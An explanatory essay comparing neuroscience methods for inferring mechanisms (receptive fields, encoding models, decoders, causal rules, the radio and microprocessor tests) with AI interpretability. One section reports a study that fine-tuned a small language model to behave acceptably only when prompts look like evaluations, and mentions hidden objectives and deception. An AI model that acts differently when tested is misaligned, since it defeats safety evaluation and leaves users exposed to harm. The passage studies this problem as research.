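# What neuroscience teaches about inferring internal mechanisms from behaviour and recordings

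## What would it mean to recover a mechanism, and from what data?

One of the main aims of neuroscience is to explain how a brain turns what an animal senses into what the animal does. Neuroscientists have no design document for the brain, so they work backwards from the animal's behaviour and whatever brain activity their instruments can record. Interpretability researchers, who study the artificial neural networks behind current AI, face a similar task, because training sets a network's internal numbers automatically. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of that field, engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of what brain research might offer AI safety, says neuroscientists have a head start of several decades on the problem. Both fields usually aim to recover a "mechanism",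 and the word must be defined before anyone can say which data would reveal one.

### Behaviour and mechanism

*The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of David Marr's 1982 book on vision, uses the example of a supermarket cash register. Someone who spent a day writing down every price entered and every total shown could notice that each total is the sum of the prices, and could predict the next day's totals without error. But they couldn't tell from these records whether the register contains gearwheels or a chip, whether it adds digit by digit or looks up sums in a stored table, or what it does when a total is too long for the display.

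Answering those questions means describing the mechanism. *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes mechanisms as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes. Rival definitions followed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a "minimal" one that philosophers have broadly adopted. In plain words, a mechanism is the parts of a system, what each part does, and how they fit together to produce the system's behaviour. A list of the parts and what each one does therefore doesn't describe a mechanism unless it also includes how those activities depend on one another.

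A mechanism is also always the mechanism *of* something. A cash register's mechanism for adding includes the gearwheels that carry a digit but not the spring that opens the drawer. The question "How does the brain work?" is therefore too vague to answer, while "How does a person judge depth with two eyes?" might have an answer.

Descartes, in *Principles of Philosophy*, imagined a craftsman who makes two equally reliable clocks that look alike from the outside but are completely different inside. He was satisfied with an account that fits all the phenomena, since medicine and mechanics need nothing more. Whether he was right depends on what the account is for. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation if it matches them by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level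 of detail. Its example is a language model trained on a person's diary, which may copy the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. Such a question is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs on which the model was fitted, and on such questions two systems whose behaviour otherwise matches can give different answers because their mechanisms differ.

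### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers can have more or less access to a system, and it helps to rank the evidence by how far inside it reaches.

Input-output data record what went into a system and what it did, but nothing that happened inside it. For human perception, the main source is psychophysics, which measures how people's judgements change with the stimulus. These measurements can still reveal something about the inside. Marr notes that people can match any colour with a suitable mixture of three primaries mainly because the eye has three types of cone, so this behaviour reflects a fact about the eye's parts. In 1960 Bela Julesz generated pairs of random-dot images that were identical except for a central square, which he had shifted sideways in one of them. Each image alone looks like noise, but a viewer who sees one with each eye sees a square floating in space. The visual system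 can therefore derive depth from the mismatch between the two images, without a recognisable object in either. Werner Reichardt and Tomaso Poggio found equations for how a housefly steers towards a small target, given the target's angular velocity and its angle in the visual field. The form of the equations gave some information about the simplest wiring that could produce this behaviour, but did not show what the fly's actual wiring was.

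Recording data are measurements of activity inside a system while it runs. In the 1920s, amplifiers let Edgar Adrian detect the tiny voltage changes that accompany nerve signals, and by the end of the 1930s physiologists could record from single neurons, the cells that carry those signals. In 1953, Horace Barlow reported that one type of cell in the frog's retina fires most strongly when a small dark disc moves quickly back and forth. The same disc makes an intact frog turn and snap, so Barlow proposed that the cells were "bug detectors". David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel then studied neurons' responses in the visual cortex, and for a while it seemed that researchers could work through the whole brain this way.

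The obvious limit was how few neurons could be recorded at once, and although that number has grown enormously, recordings are still incomplete. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers can now simultaneously record about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, roughly 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish, and up to a million neurons in the mouse cortex, or around 1% of the mouse's brain. These recordings rely on calcium imaging, in which active neurons glow under a microscope. Calcium imaging typically takes between 1 and 30 frames a second, which is too slow to detect the individual electrical pulses, or spikes, of many neurons. Electrodes can detect spikes, but only from hundreds to a few thousand cells. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons simultaneously. In humans, single-neuron recording happens only in clinical settings and samples very small volumes,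 while functional MRI scans average over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

An intervention is a deliberate change to internal activity or structure, made to see what follows. Much of the early human evidence came instead from injury and disease. Marr describes a 1973 lecture by the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington about patients with damage to the right parietal lobe. They could recognise a water pail or a clarinet from the side, but had trouble when they saw it from an unusual angle, such as end-on. Their deficit shows that recognition has separable components, and roughly which tissue one of them depends on. In animals, experimenters can choose the target. They switch cells on or off by passing small currents through electrodes or by using optogenetics, a genetic technique that makes selected neurons respond to light. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* reports that techniques for imposing a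 detailed pattern of activity on many neurons are not yet widely used. As of 2025, mapping the causal influence of every neuron on every other had only been proposed, even in the worm.

The wiring diagram, which neuroscientists call a connectome, is the full list of connections between units. A unit is any single element whose activity can be measured, such as a neuron. To make a connectome, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, photograph them under an electron microscope and trace each cell from slice to slice. The worm's connectome came first, in 1986, and cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. Complete diagrams of adult fruit fly brains now exist. The largest dense reconstruction for the mouse covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons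 and 523 million automatically detected synapses (the junctions between neurons). A similar volume of human cortex contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully proofread 104 of them.

This ranking is by degree of access, and higher-ranked evidence does not make the rest redundant. Electron microscopy shows which neurons touch each other, but little about the receptors and signalling chemicals that determine a connection's strength. Zanichelli and colleagues consider inferring function from structure an unsolved problem, and add that recordings without interventions are often not enough to determine a model's parameters. Datasets that include both wiring and activity from the same individual would help, but they are exceptionally rare. For most of the field's history, neuroscientists have had to combine a little of each kind of evidence from different animals.

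### Marr's three levels

Marr would not have been satisfied by more data of any kind. He was at first enthusiastic about single-neuron recording, but came to think that physiology and psychophysics described the behaviour of cells and people without explaining it. If someone found a "grandmother cell", which fires only when one's grandmother comes into view, we would know that it existed, but not why it existed or how the brain built it from simpler cells. Marr's test of whether we understood something was whether we could program it on a computer. He applied this test to his own theory of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, and was disappointed because, even if the theory was correct, it gave no guidance on how to program a mechanical arm.

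What was missing, he argued, was a separation between levels of explanation. The cash register shows how they differ.

The computational level concerns what problem the device solves and why it solves that one. A cash register has to add, because the rules shoppers expect a bill to follow together define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, splitting them into two piles leaves the total cost the same, and a refund cancels a purchase.

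The algorithmic level describes how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure it uses to get from one to the other. A register might use decimal digits and add them from right to left, carrying when needed. It could also use binary, where thirty-seven is 100101, with a procedure suited to that representation.

The implementational level is the physical system that carries out the procedure. Different systems can carry out the same procedure. A child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the cash register's transistors, and two of Marr's contemporaries built a noughts-and-crosses player out of wooden Tinkertoys.

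Marr held that the levels constrain each other only loosely, so explaining a system at one level may not explain it at the next. He assigned anatomy and most of neurophysiology to the implementational level, and urged extreme caution in using recordings to infer an algorithm. He thought psychophysics was better suited to studying algorithms, because different algorithms fail in different ways under difficult conditions. His own example was stereo vision. Mainly psychophysical evidence persuaded him and Poggio that the brain did not use their first algorithm, so they replaced it but kept their account of the computational problem.

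Marr considered the computational level the most important, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. One can doubt that ranking and still accept the separation between levels. He also remarked that physiologists had been lucky, because someone who recorded from single elements of an ordinary computer would be unlikely to discover what any of them did. Two researchers tested this conjecture on a microprocessor much later.

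### Artificial neural networks and the borrowed toolkit

An artificial neural network is a large calculation made of many small, similar steps. Each unit takes in numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function *f*:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The result *a* is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the final outputs closer to the desired ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how the transformer, the design behind current language models, extends this scheme. A transformer cuts text into fragments called tokens ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness") and turns each into a list of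 numbers. Each layer then updates these numbers using information from the surrounding text, so the numbers for "bat" may lose their animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the transformer assigns a probability to every possible next token.

A researcher with the model's files can read every weight and every activation, without noise, for any input, and can change any of them. In Marr's terms, the implementation is fully known. The training objective is also known, in a sense, but Keller and Eisenmann point out that nobody can predict from the objective, the data and the architecture what abilities will emerge. The learned procedure, which belongs to the algorithmic level, is still unknown. The levels are loosely coupled here too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of language models in which the algorithm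 stayed fairly constant across training and model size, while the components that carried it out changed.

To find such procedures, interpretability researchers use methods with close relatives in neuroscience, many of which *NeuroAI for AI Safety* sets side by side.

| In neuroscience | In AI interpretability | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves | Tuning curves of artificial units; top-activating examples | Finds which inputs change a unit's activity, and by how much |
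| Decoders | Probes | Fits a model that predicts a property of the input or behaviour from internal activity |
| Lesions | Ablations | Removes or silences a part and looks for what fails |
| Stimulation | Steering | Pushes internal activity in a chosen direction and looks for the effect |
| Connectome | Weights | Reads off the connections between units |

The pairs do not match exactly. The weights include the strength and sign of every connection, which a connectome from electron microscopy mostly lacks. A lesion destroys tissue, whereas *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists several common forms of ablation: setting activations to zero, setting them to their average, adding random noise, or swapping in the values from a different input. But the reasoning is the same in both fields and has the same gaps. Hu and colleagues separate several claims that are easy to confuse: that a part carries some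 information, that the system uses the information, that the part performs a particular operation on it, and that the operations depend on one another in a particular way. A decoder or probe supports only the claim that the information is present. A lesion or ablation can show that behaviour depends on a part, but this leaves several possible accounts of what the part does.

### Why alignment researchers ask

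AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Developers judge alignment mainly by running safety tests and observing how the model behaves. Suppose two models give the same acceptable answer to every test, but one refuses dangerous requests because they are dangerous, while the other refuses when the prompt resembles a test. This difference will appear only after release, when answering a dangerous request could cause real harm.

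Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, built a harmless model of this kind by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. It complied perfectly when the prompt carried explicit signs of an evaluation, but behaved differently when prompts with the same meaning lacked those signs. This establishes that ordinary training can produce the pattern and that a clean test record cannot rule it out, but it is not evidence that other models develop the pattern without being deliberately trained to. A hidden objective or deliberate deception, the cases alignment researchers fear most, would look the same from the outside.

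One response is to design better tests. *Position* (2026), a paper defending behavioural testing, argues that well-chosen tests can distinguish systems that earn similar scores by different strategies, and that findings about internal parts are hard to translate into general statements about how a system will act. Both points are fair, and a varied set of tests rules out more rival explanations than a benchmark score. But tests help least with a model that behaves differently when it is being tested, because it will show the same test behaviour on any new test it can recognise as one. The natural recourse for such a model is to look inside, but the value of doing so depends on whether the methods in the table recover mechanisms or only describe activity.

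## What do receptive fields, encoding models and decoders establish?

Much of this toolkit comes from experiments on cat vision. In *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (1962), Hubel and Wiesel described 303 cells in the cat's primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. They anaesthetised and paralysed each cat, faced it towards a screen and lowered a fine electrode into its cortex. Whenever the electrode picked up a single cell, they shone spots, slits and edges of light on the screen to find out which changed the cell's firing. The region where light can change a cell's firing is the cell's receptive field. According to *A computational theory of visual receptive fields* (2013), Sherrington had earlier introduced the term for the area of the body's surface where a stimulus could cause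 a reflex.

### Simple and complex cells

Signals from the retina pass through a relay, the lateral geniculate nucleus, on their way to V1. Cells in the retina and the relay have round receptive fields: light in the centre excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring suppresses it, or the other way round. Hubel and Wiesel found no such cells in the cortex. They classed 233 of the 303 cortical cells as "simple". A simple cell's field consists of side-by-side excitatory and inhibitory strips with straight boundaries, so the cell responds best to a slit of light that lines up with an excitatory strip and fills it. Turning the slit by 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. Lighting up the whole field had little effect because the excitation and inhibition cancelled out. The experimenters could usually use a map of the strips to predict, at least roughly,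 how the cell would respond to other shapes.

The other 70 cells were "complex". Small spots of light gave no useful map of their receptive fields. A complex cell also preferred a slit or edge at a particular angle, but it responded to that stimulus almost anywhere in its receptive field.

Hubel and Wiesel then proposed wiring that would explain these responses. If several relay cells with their excitatory centres in a row all connect to one cortical cell, that cell will respond to a slit along the row. If several simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different positions all connect to another cell, that cell will respond to the angle wherever the slit falls.

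The proposal was a further inference, and Hubel and Wiesel called their diagrams "obviously tentative". Ideally, they wrote, one would find a cell's properties and then examine each of its inputs, but the techniques of the day seemed hopelessly inadequate for that in the cortex. They relied instead on indirect evidence. The strips were about as wide as the centres of the relay cells' fields, and cells that preferred the same angle sat together in columns, where they were likely to be connected. They could not tell from this evidence whether the connections were even excitatory because, as they pointed out, one could replace any excitatory connection in their diagram with an inhibitory one from a relay cell of the opposite type and get the same receptive field.

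Researchers later found reasons to doubt Hubel and Wiesel's scheme, in which simple cells feed complex cells. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005) reviews evidence that simple and complex cells are the ends of a continuum, and that many complex cells may differ from simple ones only in the strength of their inhibitory inputs. If so, a complex cell needn't sit one stage above the simple cells. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for a hierarchy, from a dataset that combines neurons' activity with their wiring. In the upper layers of mouse V1, neurons tolerated more variation in their preferred image than the neurons that fed them, which is the direction the scheme predicts. But this is a tendency across many cells in another species, and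 finding it required a wiring diagram.

### The spike-triggered average

Hubel and Wiesel found the best stimulus for a complex cell by trial and error, and they noted the risk of misjudging how elaborate it needed to be. The spike-triggered average removes some of the guesswork. The experimenter shows the cell a long series of random images, in which the brightness of every pixel varies independently. Each time the cell fires, the computer saves the image that came just before, and at the end it averages all the saved images. A pixel that has no influence on the cell was as often bright as dark before a spike, so it averages out to grey. A pixel that excites the cell when bright comes out bright. In symbols, if **x**ₜ is the list of pixel values just before time *t*, *y*ₜ the number of spikes at that time and *N* the total number of spikes, the average is

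STA = (1/*N*) Σ *y*ₜ**x**ₜ

The average becomes a working model of the cell when it supplies the first stage of the linear-nonlinear-Poisson (LNP) model, which has three:

- **Linear.** Multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results: *u* = *k*₁*x*₁ + … + *k*ₙ*x*ₙ. The list of weights is called a filter, and the spike-triggered average estimates it up to an overall scale.
- **Nonlinear.** Convert *u* into a firing rate with a fixed curve, *f*(*u*). The curve is needed because a cell can't fire at a negative rate, and can't fire faster than a few hundred spikes a second. To find it, plot the cell's actual firing against *u* and draw a smooth line through the points.
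- **Poisson.** Generate spikes at random with that average rate.

To illustrate the model, Carandini and colleagues fitted it to 100 seconds of responses from a guinea pig's ganglion cell (an output cell of the retina) to a randomly flickering spot. They then tested it on a new flicker sequence. At one moment the filter's output was 63, which the curve converted to 117 spikes a second. Over the whole test, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in the firing rate. But the spot's average brightness and contrast were the same in the test as in the data used for fitting. When contrast rises, a ganglion cell's filter becomes weaker and shorter, so a filter measured at one contrast predicts responses poorly at another.

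The weights also don't show how the retina is wired. The retina contains an estimated 60 to 80 types of cell, and a network of them processes the response to light before it reaches a ganglion cell. The model replaces this network with a single weighted sum because its builders only wanted to predict the cell's spikes from the light at the eye.

### A worked example with two pixels

An invented unit, whose contents are known in advance, shows when the average gets the weights right. Suppose an image has two pixels, *a* and *b*, which vary independently around zero according to a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 1. The unit's response is

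*r* = max(0, 2*a* + *b*)

so *a* counts twice as much as *b*. Now multiply each image by the response it produced, and average. For Gaussian images there is a shortcut: the answer is the matrix of covariances between the pixels, times the true weights, times the average slope of the nonlinearity. The pixels here are independent, so the matrix changes nothing. The slope is 1 when 2*a* + *b* is positive and 0 otherwise, so on average it is one half. The result is (1, 0.5), which has the correct ratio of 2 to 1. (The spike-triggered average also divides by the average response, which changes the length of the answer but not its direction.)

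Suppose instead that the pixels have a correlation of 0.5, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph might. The first entry becomes (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, and the second becomes (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Anyone who took these values at face value would conclude that the two pixels matter almost equally. Some of *a*'s influence is wrongly attributed to *b* because the two pixels tend to be bright together.

Multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix restores (1, 0.5). This correction is exact when the pixels follow a correlated Gaussian distribution, but generally not otherwise, and natural images are not Gaussian. Experimenters therefore face a trade-off between random noise, which lets them estimate a filter cleanly, and natural images, which are closer to what the cell normally receives.

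Now change the unit to

*r* = *a*² + *b*²

With independent pixels, every image is as likely as its negative, and the unit responds the same way to both, so the spike-triggered average is zero. The unit therefore seems not to respond to the pixels at all. Real complex cells cause the same problem because they respond equally to light and dark bars.

Spike-triggered covariance deals with this by measuring the spread of the saved images instead of their average. Across all images, the variance along *a* is 1. When the images are weighted by the response, it is the average of *a*²(*a*² + *b*²) divided by the average of *a*² + *b*², which is 4/2 = 2. The variance along *b* also doubles. If the image had a third pixel with no effect on the unit, the variance along that pixel would stay at 1. The method therefore distinguishes the plane of *a* and *b* from the other directions in which images can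 vary.

It can't go further, because the variance has doubled in every direction within the plane. The unit might contain one filter for *a* and another for *b*, and add their squares. Or its filters might be (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2, whose squares have the same sum for every image. More data or a cleverer analysis wouldn't help, since all such pairs of perpendicular filters give identical responses. The number of parts can't be determined either, because four parts that square only the positive values of *a*, −*a*, *b* and −*b* produce the same output as two parts that square *a* and *b* whatever their sign.

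A standard model of complex cells, called the energy model, has this form. It squares the outputs of two striped filters, one shifted against the other by a quarter of a cycle, and adds the results. In their review, Carandini and colleagues report that for most complex cells in cat V1, spike-triggered covariance found two striped features about a quarter of a cycle apart. This fits the energy model, but it would also fit a model with both filters shifted by the same fraction of a cycle, or a row of staggered simple cells of the kind that Hubel and Wiesel imagined. Carandini and colleagues call the agreement "not entirely surprising", because the method is built to find squared terms. In monkeys, the same analysis found extra features for some complex cells, and some of these features suppressed the response.

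### Encoding models and the noise ceiling

For many cells, no small set of pixel filters predicts the response well. An encoding model gets round this by first converting the stimulus into a list of features, *φ*₁ to *φ*ₘ, and then predicting the response as a weighted sum of those features:

*r̂* = *w*₁*φ*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₘ*φ*ₘ(*x*)

The features can be anything a computer can calculate from the stimulus, such as the strength of stripes at each angle or the activations of an artificial neural network given the same image. The researcher chooses the features, and fitting determines only the weights.

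With enough features, a model can fit any recording perfectly, noise included. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026), for instance, uses the responses of 102 V1 neurons to 450 images, far fewer images than a network has activations. It compresses the activations into 25 combinations before fitting the weights. It also uses cross-validation, as nearly everyone now does, which means dividing the images into several groups, fitting the weights on all but one group, predicting the responses to the group left out, and repeating until each group has been left out once. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to the left-out images.

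Cross-validation guards against mistaking noise for signal, but it doesn't test how well the model predicts responses to another kind of stimulus, because the held-out images come from the same collection. Carandini and colleagues describe a monkey experiment that tested this with flashed gratings, rapid sequences of natural images, and movies that imitated natural viewing. A receptive field estimated from one kind of stimulus predicted responses to that kind better than responses to the others.

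A high score doesn't show that the brain computes the chosen features either, because features that correlate with the true ones also predict activity, as pixel *b* did. Artificial networks trained on large amounts of speech are very good at predicting activity recorded inside the skulls of people listening to a podcast, and many researchers have treated them as models of human speech perception. Mesgarani (2026) fitted encoding models on features from three such networks and on six simpler families of features, including sound frequencies, phonemes, grammar and word meaning. The study then measured how much of the predictable activity the different sets explained in common. The simpler features could account for most of the networks' success. Features of the sound alone left a remainder unexplained, which was related to meaning and grew with the size of the network.

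Even a perfect model couldn't predict a neuron's response exactly, because the same image produces a different number of spikes each time. Suppose a neuron's average responses to different images have a variance of 6, and its responses to repeats of one image have a variance of 4. A perfect model would then explain 60% of the variance in single responses. This limit is called the noise ceiling. Averaging each image over ten repeats cuts the noise variance to 0.4 and raises the ceiling to 94%. To compare results fairly, researchers usually divide the share of variance a model explains by the noise ceiling. A model that explains 30% of the variance in single responses therefore explains 50% of the explainable variance.

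Ceilings vary widely between recordings. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) gives median ceilings of 0.71 and 0.83 for two monkeys, in a brain area that responds to objects. In *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026), the reliability of the V1 recordings averages 0.92, but only because the researchers kept the 50 most reliable of 512 channels. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* (2023) instead uses the agreement between animals as its ceiling. Its best models reached 90% of that ceiling, but this figure can't be compared with a percentage of explainable variance.

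### How much of V1 do the models explain?

In 2005, Carandini and colleagues estimated that conventional models of V1 explained about 40% of the explainable variance during simulated natural viewing. Models of the retina explained around 80%, although for simpler stimuli. Models of V4, a later visual area, explained about 10%.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field made a more pessimistic estimate, that about 85% of what V1 does is unexplained, and Olshausen titled a talk *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*. Carandini and colleagues report that the figure combines two estimates. Electrodes tend to find the cells that fire most, so experimenters may have missed up to 60% of the neurons in V1. For the cells they did study, models explained 30 to 40% of the variance. Multiplying the remaining 0.4 by 0.3 or 0.4 gives about 15% explained. This is a rough measure of ignorance, and using it this way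 equates explained variance with understanding.

Contributors to the review disagreed about what the failures meant. David Tolhurst described an experiment in which a linear filter alone predicted the responses of the best-predicted simple cell to 500 photographs with a correlation of 0.73. Tolhurst saw little sign that nonlinear effects changed which features drive a simple cell. Olshausen replied, in effect, that this worked for still pictures. With moving natural scenes, the models missed entire bursts of activity and predicted others that did not occur, and Olshausen doubted that small corrections would fix this.

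Models of responses to still images have improved greatly since then. Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, recorded 29,608 neurons in the V1 of six mice while showing each animal more than 30,000 natural images. An artificial neural network fitted to these recordings explained 73% of the explainable variance, against 31% for a linear-nonlinear model. The often-quoted figure of "over 70%" is for mice. On an existing dataset of 166 monkey neurons, the network explained 56%, where the previous best was 50%.

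Ding and colleagues report a median noise-corrected correlation of 0.71 for 33,714 mouse neurons. Squaring this gives roughly half of the explainable variance. In *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), models of 438 monkey V1 neurons (84% of those recorded) passed a fairly low threshold, a correlation of 0.4 with the averaged response.

These numbers are real progress, but they slightly overstate how well the models do. Du and colleagues analysed only the 14,504 of 29,608 neurons that responded reliably to repeated images. Multiplying 73% by that fraction, following Olshausen and Field, gives 36%. That may be too low, since some of the unreliable neurons were probably just hard to measure. But mouse V1 also carries signals about the animal's behaviour, and a score based on the response to the image leaves these out. The comparison with 2005 is also imperfect, because the earlier figure was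 for movies.

Better prediction also made new experiments possible. Ding and colleagues used their fitted network to design, for each neuron, a set of images that looked as different from one another as possible while still driving the neuron strongly. The next day they showed the images to the same mice. The model had predicted that the images would evoke at least 85% of the response to the neuron's single best image, and the measured responses were about 75%. For many neurons, a strong response required a fixed pattern in one part of the receptive field, but almost any crop of a certain texture worked in the other part. Nobody had described such cells before, and they don't fit Hubel and Wiesel's categories. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that also predicts responses to new kinds of stimulus.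 However, predicting this well does not show that a model shares the brain's mechanism.

An equation that describes a cell's responses well may not establish the mechanism that produces them. A V1 cell responds less to its preferred pattern when a second pattern is laid over it, even if the second pattern alone has no effect. In 1992 David Heeger explained this with a circuit in which neighbouring cells inhibit one another, so that each cell's response is divided by the activity of the group. The equation was very successful, but by 2005, as Carandini and colleagues note, its own proponents favoured a very different physiological explanation, while "the arithmetic remains more or less the same".

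### Decoders

A decoder works in the opposite direction, predicting the stimulus or the behaviour from neural activity. The usual decoder takes a weighted sum of the activity of many units and applies a threshold. It is fitted on some trials and tested on others. When Du and colleagues showed mice pictures of 16 kinds of texture, a decoder using V1 activity identified the right kind from a single presentation 53.3% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. V1 activity therefore contains a lot of information about texture.

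A decoder can recover information that the mouse doesn't use. In the two-pixel example, suppose an animal has one neuron whose activity equals *a* and another whose activity equals *b*, and it presses a lever whenever *a* is positive. A decoder can recover *b* from the second neuron, but removing that neuron wouldn't change when the animal presses the lever. If *a* and *b* have a correlation of 0.5, the second neuron's activity also predicts the behaviour, because *b* has the same sign as *a* two-thirds of the time.

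Everything people see of a face passes through their retinas, so a powerful enough decoder could tell faces from houses using retinal activity alone. That wouldn't show that the retina recognises faces, because the decoder would do most of the computation. This is one reason to prefer simple decoders. If a weighted sum can extract some information, a neuron further along could extract it too. But this shows only that the information is available in a convenient form, not that any other neuron uses it.

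Failure to decode a variable is also weak evidence that the neurons don't carry it. For example, no threshold on a weighted sum of the two neurons' activity can determine whether *a* and *b* have the same sign, even though their combined activity contains that information.

Researchers easily slip from showing that information can be decoded from neural activity to claiming that the brain uses it. Ding and colleagues worried that their synthetic images might look alike to a mouse, whose eyesight is poor. They found that a decoder could tell two images apart from V1 activity with a median accuracy of 80%, where guessing would give 50%, and concluded that the differences were "perceptually accessible". The result shows that the difference reaches V1, but not that the mouse can tell the images apart, which would take a behavioural test.

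### What the two kinds of model license about cause

*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) shows which causal conclusions follow from such results. The rules were developed for brain imaging, but they apply to any measured feature of activity, including a single neuron's firing rate.

In a stimulus-based experiment, the condition comes before the brain activity, as when someone hears a sound. In a response-based experiment, it comes after, as when a researcher uses brain activity to predict which hand a person will move. The difference matters because an experimenter can assign stimuli at random but not responses. Random assignment rules out any hidden factor that influences both the stimulus and the brain.

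They call a feature relevant in encoding if its activity, taken alone, varies with the condition. They call it relevant in decoding if the best possible decoder gets worse without it, even with all the other features still available. A feature can be relevant in either sense without being relevant in the other.

Suppose one sensor picks up the brain's response to a sound plus a background rhythm caused by drowsiness, and a second sensor picks up only the rhythm. Subtracting the second signal from the first isolates the response, so a good decoder uses both sensors even though the sound doesn't affect the second. Weichwald and colleagues say that such a feature provides "brain state context". The opposite can happen when the sound affects region B only through region A. A decoder that already has A's signal gains nothing from B's, so B looks irrelevant even though the sound affects it.

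The table gives the conclusions that remain.

| Relevant in encoding? | Relevant in decoding? | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not tested | The feature is an effect of the stimulus | Inconclusive |
| No | Not tested | It is not an effect | It is not a cause |
| Not tested | Yes or no | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Yes | Yes | It is an effect, direct or indirect | Inconclusive |
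| Yes | No | It is an indirect effect | It is not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | It is not an effect, but provides context | It is not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | It is neither an effect nor context | It is neither a cause nor context |

A decoder on its own supports no causal conclusion in either kind of experiment. An encoding model with randomised stimuli supports the conclusion that the stimulus affects the feature, which is what a receptive field or tuning curve establishes. This is a modest claim, since one can plot a tuning curve even for a transistor in a microprocessor. No entry in the right-hand column identifies a cause of behaviour. Recordings can rule out candidate causes, but a hidden factor that drives both the activity and the response could always explain a positive result.

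The rules also require that no two influences cancel each other exactly, which would hide a real effect, and that there is enough data to detect every dependence. "Direct" is relative to the features that were measured. An effect that passes through an unrecorded neuron counts as direct, and in most brains nearly all neurons are unrecorded.

Weichwald and colleagues tried the method on 18 people, recording their brain waves through 120 electrodes on the scalp. Each trial began with a blank scene as the instruction to rest. After five seconds, a target appeared as the instruction to plan a reaching movement. The encoding model identified many rhythms that the instruction affected, but couldn't distinguish direct effects from indirect ones. Adding a decoding model showed that rhythms in some higher areas, including the anterior cingulate cortex, carried no further information about the instruction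 once the others were known, so the instruction reached them only through other cortical activity. The direct effects were therefore on rhythms of 8 to 14 cycles a second over the movement areas, the visual areas or both.

They also reconsidered a review of emotional memory, which took the correlation between activity in the amygdala and the hippocampus as support for the view that the amygdala strengthens memory by acting on the hippocampus. If that view is right, amygdala activity should predict memory, but should stop predicting it once hippocampal activity is known. Both results would also appear if the hippocampus drove the amygdala and, separately, memory. The results would therefore establish only that the amygdala is not a direct cause of memory. Testing whether it is an indirect cause would require changing amygdala activity and seeing whether memory changed.

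## What happened when neuroscience methods were applied to a microprocessor?

Weichwald and colleagues' rules come from logic alone. A more direct way to check a method is to try it on a system whose mechanism people already know. Researchers call such independent knowledge "ground truth", and neuroscientists almost never have it. Without it, Eric Jonas writes in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, neuroscientists can't tell whether an analysis will be useful until they have the data, or whether the data will be useful until they have tested the analysis. Jonas and Konrad Kording tried to break this circle by studying a microprocessor, much as Marr had imagined decades before.

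### A radio and a computer

Yuri Lazebnik had already described a similar test in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). He studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Researchers in the field were publishing about 10,000 papers a year, but they seemed to understand the process less with each new fact. A school mathematics teacher had once advised Lazebnik to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components.

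His biologists buy a large supply of identical working radios, open them, and sort the components by shape and colour. Then they remove components one at a time. Someone finds that removing a certain wire stops the music. The wire only connects a long metal rod to the rest of the radio, so the rod becomes the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory then shows that a radio can play without the rod, but not without a certain graphite object, which becomes the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines whether the radio needs the rod or the graphite object. An engineer would probably see two aerials for two wavebands and a switch for choosing between them, but the biologists have no concept of a waveband, even though all their experiments give correct results.

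Lazebnik conceded that this research would sometimes be enough to fix a radio, for instance if one component was visibly burnt. It would not help if several adjustable components were out of tune, because the fault would not show in their appearance or connections. He thought engineers succeed because circuit diagrams give them a standard, quantitative language, which lets them recognise an amplifier even in an unfamiliar device. Some biologists objected that cells are too complex for engineering methods. He replied that an approach that works poorly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complex one.

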